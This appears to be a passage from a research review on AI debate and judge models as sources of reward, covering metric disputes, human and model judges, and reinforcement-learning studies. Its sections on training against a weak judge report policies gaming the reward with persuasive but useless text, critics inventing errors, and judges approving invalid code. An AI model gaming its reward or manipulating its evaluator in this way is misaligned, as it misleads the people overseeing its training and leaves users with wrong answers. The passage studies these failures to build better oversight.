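A judge that ignores critics can still seem to defer more to a strong critic than to a weak one, because the strong critic's mistakes are on harder questions. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If a weak critic makes half its mistakes on easy questions and half on hard ones, the judge is right on 70% of the questions that critic gets wrong. If a strong critic makes mistakes only on hard questions, the judge is right on 50% of the questions that critic gets wrong.

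The same effect weakens the evidence within each pairing. Even a judge that ignored the critic would do worse on the questions the critic got wrong, because they are harder, and models from the same family may also tend to fail on the same questions. If difficulty explains the rest of the fall from 0.903 to 0.564, the full fall is an upper estimate of the harm done by deference. A better test would score the same solution before and after the judge reads a mistaken critic. Log-probability scores would suit this test because they also show changes too small to reverse a verdict.

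Judges can also overrule a critic. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With *n* nodes, the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program accepted any total from *n* upwards. The critic noticed the correct minimum in its written reasoning, but it had been instructed not to change its position, so it kept supporting the program. The judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, found that the program returned a tree with a total of 5, and rejected both the program and the critic's assessment. In a logic puzzle from the Opus pairing, the judge rejected a solution the critic had endorsed, after returning to an objection the critic had raised and dropped.

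Elasky and colleagues rightly present both cases as successes for debate, though a judge that copied the critic's stance would have accepted both wrong solutions.

### Accuracy and the macro-F1 dispute

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy can hide the fact that a judge always trusts the proposer. Their example was the Opus pairing in consultancy, where they said the judge always agreed with the consultant. The proposer was right 60.8% of the time, so such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, and its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct.

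The example fits a hypothetical judge better than it fits Opus 4.5. The error rates published in May imply that Opus 4.5 rejected about one in seven solutions in consultancy, and its macro-F1 in the table above is 0.615. It still leaned heavily towards accepting solutions, much like the untuned GPT-4-Turbo judge that sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

Another debate researcher objected publicly that macro-F1 could favor debate unfairly, because it gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject in more equal numbers. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but a judge that accepts 50% of solutions has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% has a macro-F1 of 0.40. If consultancy only makes a judge accept more solutions, the judge's macro-F1 could fall even though it is no worse at telling correct solutions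 from incorrect ones.

Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and calculated how large the effect could be. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, judges that guessed at random, accepting answers at the observed rates, would have a macro-F1 of 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. This difference of 0.011 is far smaller than the observed difference of 0.141.

They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions accepted plus the share of wrong ones rejected, minus 1. It is 0 for any judge that guesses at random, however often it accepts. Debate still had a significant lead in the same five pairings. It also led significantly in these five on plain accuracy, by about 11 points in both logic pairings, 8 for the larger Qwen models on code, and 5 and 2.5 on mathematics. The reply settles whether debate beat consultancy, although a gain of 2.5 points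 is modest.

The same researcher also objected that a critic free to agree is closer to an assistant grader than to an opponent. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol isn't adversarial. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how a judge would respond to a critic trying to mislead it, which becomes a concern once debaters are trained on the judge's verdicts.

### Human judges before and after debate

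People can become more confident after hearing arguments without becoming more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) measured human judges' Brier scores before and after each protocol. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, so the judges started slightly worse than that and did better than it only after debate.

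Carro, Mester and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Each participant chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development, such as quantum computers, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and answered again.

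Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, and average confidence from 58 to 68. About 21% switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, confidence rose more, from 57 to 73, but accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

The debate group started unusually low, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so it isn't clearly above 50% or the consultancy group's 49%. The results are therefore better evidence that people corrected themselves than that they ended up reliable. People's confidence was informative but too high. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the question in groups, those with a confidence of at least 85 after the debate were right 75% of the time.

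Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models. The table shows the accuracy of the people and of six of the models when the models' prompts included no added belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
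| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant only for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma. The paper's title is too sweeping, because GPT-5.2 did improve. Most of the models already knew the answers, so they had less room to improve than people did, but this can't explain why Gemma fell to about the level of guessing. The other two small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly.

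To make the starting points more similar, Carro and colleagues put a true or false general belief in the models' prompts. A model might be told that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. Among judges given false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. These were probably not beliefs in the sense discussed earlier. The models were told to answer from an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a model that kept its answer may only have been following the first instruction.

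Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. They cite Kenton and colleagues' 2024 finding that, without hidden information, debate can lower accuracy when the judge is much weaker than the debaters or is the same model. Gemma is much weaker than the debaters, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be close enough to Opus 4.5 to count as the same model. People don't fit this pattern, since they presumably knew far less about these topics than the debaters and still improved.

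The two studies also differ in whether a judge could improve by deferring. Elasky and colleagues' critic chose its own side, so a judge could improve just by copying a critic that was usually right. Carro and colleagues assigned sides to equally capable models, so their judges had to work out which argument was better in order to improve. This difference may explain why weak models improved more often in Elasky and colleagues' study. Running both kinds of debate on the same questions, with the same judges, would test this explanation.

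## Training a stronger model on a weak judge's score

Elasky and colleagues tested their judges on a fixed set of solutions. But when a judge's score is used as a reward, training changes the model's answers in whatever direction raises the score, so the judge can become less reliable even though the judge itself stays the same.

### The same judge on different answers

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 45 correct ones and 15 wrong ones, so the probability that an accepted answer is correct is 45/60, or 0.75. Training then makes the policy's wrong answers more convincing, and the judge accepts 70% of them. It now accepts 45 correct answers and 35 wrong ones, so the probability falls to 45/80, or 0.56, even though the judge's parameters haven't changed. The average reward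 rises from 0.60 to 0.80, so someone watching only the reward would think the policy had improved.

The same thing can happen to a continuous score. Even if 84% of the answers that scored 0.84 were correct before training, the policy may later write many more wrong answers that get this score. In the example, the judge used to be 3 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, and is now only 1.29 times as likely. Its acceptance used to raise the log-odds that an answer is correct by 1.10, and now raises them by 0.25.

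The policy may also get better at the task, which can hide the problem. Suppose training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 70%. The judge then accepts 63 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 0.75 probability of being correct, the same as at the start. But acceptance now raises the probability only from 0.70 to 0.75, whereas before training it raised it from 0.50 to 0.75.

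The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) makes this loss visible. It is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the judge before training, which accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong answers and rejects 5 correct and 35 wrong ones, it is

MCC = (45 × 35 − 15 × 5) / √(60 × 40 × 50 × 50) = 0.61

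After training, it is 0.25, whether or not the policy has also become more accurate.

Training has this effect because a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with imperfect checkers, illustrates this with a small task. A model has to make a series of replacements, but the checker looks only at the last pair in the final answer. It never rejects a correct answer, but it gives the same reward to an answer that gets only the last pair right. If that shortcut is easier to learn than the whole task, a model that learns it first gets no extra reward for learning the rest.

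### A frozen judge with and without a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a paper from Google DeepMind, measures how a judge's reliability changes during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model provides the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers never updated. The questions were competition mathematics problems from a private dataset. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

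For each solution, the researchers sampled eight verdicts from the judge and used the share that accepted the final answer as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the policy for being correct.

Without a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC declined. More and more solutions contained text meant to sway the judge that did nothing to solve the problem. One kind of manipulation appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by the 60% mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

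In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If a share *r* of the votes accepted the solution, the model got a reward of *r* for the solution and 1 − *r* for the critique. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
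|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers, but the improvement was only 2.1 percentage points. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one question as independent. Finding each peak also required the correct answers. Someone training a policy on a task without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop, so it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak.

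Part of the benefit may come from slower training. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Training without a critic at the same low rate would show how much the critic contributes.

Testing on held-out questions does little to reveal that a policy is exploiting the judge, though it usually reveals when a model has learned something that doesn't generalize. When the researchers rewarded correct answers, the policy's reward was much higher on the training questions than on held-out ones. When they rewarded the judge's score instead, the two rewards stayed close together, even as the policy was exploiting the judge. The researchers' explanation is that a judge may make the same mistakes on all kinds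 of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. If so, learning to convince the judge would generalize more easily than learning to do mathematics, and a rising reward on held-out questions would not be evidence of rising accuracy.

The researchers also tried two remedies without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led the policy to exploit the judge even faster. Making the policy write its solutions in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers write that the policy learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried without an opponent. They suspect that strong enough training would teach a policy to exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent.

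### A weaker judge and limits on the critic

To test a weaker judge, the DeepMind researchers switched off Flash Lite's hidden reasoning and limited its output to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They also added a version in which the policy could reply to the critic before the judge voted. The judge's MCC was least stable without a critic, more stable with one, and most stable when the policy could also reply. With the reply, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, whose MCC was already stable.

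With the reply, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than how good the judge is at the start. If so, measuring a judge's accuracy before training isn't enough to tell whether it will be a good source of reward.

Debate worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer. The judge favored long critiques, so the critic won on almost every question, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, every solution gets a reward near 0, and the reward no longer separates correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for exceeding them. All three limits led to similar accuracy, but they may also have kept the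 critic from explaining subtle mistakes, which would matter more on harder problems.

The critic's instructions mattered much less than its reward. Training produced the same aggressive critic whether the prompt was to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution, because the reward was the same. The policy also learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The weakened judge's critic, however, often invented errors, and the judge was easily swayed.

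The researchers can tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the policy's solutions after training. But the judge's score after a dishonest critique is harder to interpret as its belief that the answer is correct, because the score also depends on how well the critic has learned to lower it.

The judge may limit what a critic can achieve. In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic on correct answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

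### Two experiments with different results

Another group trained debaters with reinforcement learning at about the same time, and its judge became less reliable with a critic. The policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH. The policy became more accurate with a critic than with the judge alone. But the critic learned to call solutions wrong whether or not they were correct, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

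The policy could still improve because this kind of training compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a harsh critic lowers the judge's score for a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.4 and its score for a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.1. The judge now rejects both, but the correct answer still scores 0.3 higher, so the policy learns the same thing as before. A judge's verdicts can therefore become much less accurate without harming the policy, as long as its scores keep the right order.

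*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference partly to the problems used. The Qwen policy could already solve most of them, so the other group limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Word limits could also explain some of the difference, since DeepMind's critics also exploited the judge when they had no word limit. The other group's published results come from a single random seed, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

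Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026), a group that studies debate, used a log-probability score and interpreted it as the judge's belief that the proposer is correct. They didn't train a policy. Instead, they used best-of-N selection to imitate the pressure of training, because picking answers with high scores also favors whatever the judge likes. If an answer ranks *k*th from the bottom in a pool of *N*, and one draws *n* answers with replacement and keeps the best, the probability of choosing that answer is

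(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The top answer in a pool of 50 has a 2% chance of being drawn when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10, and 33% when *n* is 20.

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. A Qwen judge with 35 billion parameters answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning. On programming problems without a critic, selecting more strongly by the judge's score lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions. On ARC-AGI-1 logic puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic prevented the drop on programming problems. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on both kinds of problem but lowered it on formal proofs.

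Selecting the most damaging critiques had no clear benefit over using ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary experiments, in which a frozen critic was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Both results could be right, because best-of-N selection chooses among answers the model already writes, while reinforcement learning can produce new kinds of answers that a frozen critic isn't prepared for. Arcadia Alignment also used only ten programming problems, too few to detect a small benefit.

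### Small judges for marking schemes

Neither DeepMind nor Arcadia Alignment trained a policy on log-probability scores. Xie and colleagues tested these scores as a possible reward for answers to science questions. They graded the answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge answers "Yes" or "No" for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of the resulting scores. If three criteria have weights of 3, 1 and 1 and scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the reward is (2.7 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 5, or 0.74.

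The table compares printed verdicts, log-probability scores and probes for four sizes of Qwen3 judge. The middle columns give each method's agreement with GPT-4o's labels on science answers, measured by macro-F1. The last column gives the rubric score of a policy trained on the probe.

| Judge's parameters | Printed verdict | Log-probability score | Probe | Policy trained on probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
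| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

For the two smallest judges, the log-probability score was hardly better than the printed verdict. It was much better for the two larger judges, but the probe did better at every size. Fine-tuning the judges on GPT-4o's verdicts didn't reliably improve the log-probability score. For the judge with 1.7 billion parameters, it raised the printed verdict's macro-F1 to 0.708 but the log-probability score's only to 0.520. Arnesen and colleagues' debate judge had well-calibrated token probabilities after fine-tuning, so the benefit seems to depend on the task or the format of the training examples.

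The policy had 4 billion parameters and a rubric score of 0.232 before training. Xie and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. They used the four probes and the largest judge's printed verdicts as rewards, but not the log-probability scores. Training with the printed verdicts raised the rubric score to 0.594, compared with 0.643 for the much smaller 1.7-billion-parameter probe, and judging took almost 11 times as long.

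The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed most with GPT-4o on fixed answers, but using its scores as the reward produced the worst of the trained policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes' scores were more saturated, so GRPO had smaller differences between answers to the same question to learn from. Log-probability scores are often saturated too, so they might have the same problem.

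The comparison between the probe and the printed verdicts isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4o both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final policies. A probe that had learned GPT-4o's preferences therefore had an advantage. The independent checks compare the policy trained on the probe's scores only with the untrained policy. In a blind test, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answers on 72 of 100 questions, while GPT-4o preferred them on 80. The trained policy also scored 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, up from 33.5% before training. These checks suggest that the training worked, but they don't show that the probe was a better reward than the larger judge's verdicts.

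### Approval of invalid code

A judge's scores can also fail to reflect that a policy has gotten worse. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 421 programming problems. One was the original model, and the other two were trained from it with GRPO, one using rewards from running the code and the other using rewards from a 72-billion-parameter judge.

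In the first evaluation, about 0.4% of each version's answers were invalid Python. In the second, the rate was the same for the original model but rose to 63% and 67% for the trained versions. Most of the invalid answers had an extra closing bracket or one of the wrong type. Even so, for the version trained on the large judge's verdicts, the share of problems where that judge approved at least one of 32 answers fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%.

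The damage isn't evidence that the policy had learned to exploit the judge, because the version trained by running code showed the same damage without receiving any rewards from a judge. Fetanat couldn't determine the cause, which might have been a fault in storing or loading the models.

The result shows that a verdict's meaning can also change when the mix of valid and invalid answers changes, even if the judge never becomes more lenient toward either kind. The large judge accepted 83% of the valid answers from the version trained on its verdicts, and 61% of the invalid ones. This leniency hardly matters when almost all answers are valid, but when 67% are invalid, 59% of the approved answers can't run.

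The damage is even harder to see when a problem counts as solved if the judge approves any one of many attempts. If a judge approved each answer independently with a probability of 0.2, it would approve at least one of 32 answers 99.9% of the time. In a controlled test, Fetanat added an extra bracket to about 60% of the original model's answers, and the share of problems with an approved answer fell by only 0.24 percentage points. With an extra bracket in nearly every answer, the judge still approved at least one answer on 92% of the problems, while 0% had an answer that passed when the code was run.

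A judge with 7 billion parameters caught more of the invalid answers than the large judge did, accepting only 30% of them. Its score over 32 attempts fell by about 16 points, compared with 3 for the large judge. A larger judge therefore isn't always safer, although both judges here come from the same family. Both also had a reference solution, which a weak judge usually lacks. A simple syntax check would have exposed the problem with very little compute, but it can't show that valid code is correct.

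### Scores, verdicts and votes as rewards

None of these studies trains the same policy separately on a weak judge's continuous score, binary verdict and vote share, so they provide no direct evidence about which is hardest to exploit. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines both a binary and a continuous reward from the same judge, but that judge sees a reference answer. Oddly, the continuous reward can also be lower when the judge prints 1 for "correct" than when it prints 0. The reward is the probability of 1 if the judge prints 1, and 1 minus the probability of 0 if it prints 0. With a probability of 0.10 on 1, 0.60 on 0 and 0.30 on other tokens, an answer gets 0.10 if the judge prints 1, but 0.40 if it prints 0.

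Arcadia Alignment ran the closest comparison with a weak judge. On the programming problems, the researchers replaced the log-probability score with the share of eight verdicts that called the solution correct. The verdicts came from the same judge, which now reasoned first. Most results barely changed, but when there was no critic, the chosen solutions were more accurate than with the log-probability score. The reasoning could explain this improvement, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of using votes.

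In theory, averaging votes shouldn't make a judge harder to fool. If a judge accepts an answer with a probability of 0.75, the average reward is 0.75 whether the reward is a single sampled verdict, the share of eight sampled verdicts that accept the answer, or the probability itself. All three therefore push the policy towards answers that the judge is more likely to accept, including convincing wrong ones. DeepMind's policy learned to exploit its judge even though the reward was averaged over eight votes.

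The rewards differ in how noisy they are. Suppose the judge accepts one answer with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.60. With eight votes each, the second answer gets more accepting votes 18% of the time, and the two tie 17% of the time. With one vote each, they tie 55% of the time. This noise slows learning and may also slow exploitation, but more training can overcome it.

A verdict based on the judge's more likely token gives the same reward for a score of 0.51 as for 0.99, so the policy gains nothing by making an accepted answer more persuasive. Suppose one of 50 answers is wrong but scores 0.999, and none of the others scores above 0.99. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 random draws with replacement picks the wrong answer 33% of the time, and with 100 draws this rises to 87%. If the judge accepts 30 of the 50 answers and one of those is picked at random, the wrong answer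 is chosen only about 3% of the time. But a verdict discards the differences that made continuous scores better at finding errors in Gulati and Wunder's tests, so it is safer only if the highest scores are misleading.

GRPO can give small differences between scores too much weight. It usually divides the difference between each answer's score and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996 then have the same effect on training as scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, even if the first set differs only because of noise or the style of the answers. With verdicts based on the more likely token, every answer in the first set would get a "Yes", and the policy would learn nothing from that question.

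A continuous reward can also give partial credit. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trains models on their own soft verdicts, argues that a binary reward is too coarse when a response can meet some requirements and miss others. But as with ratings, a reward of 0.5 can reflect either partial success or the judge's uncertainty. The policy should learn to meet the remaining requirements if the response partly succeeded, but if the judge was uncertain, the policy could raise its reward just by sounding more certain.
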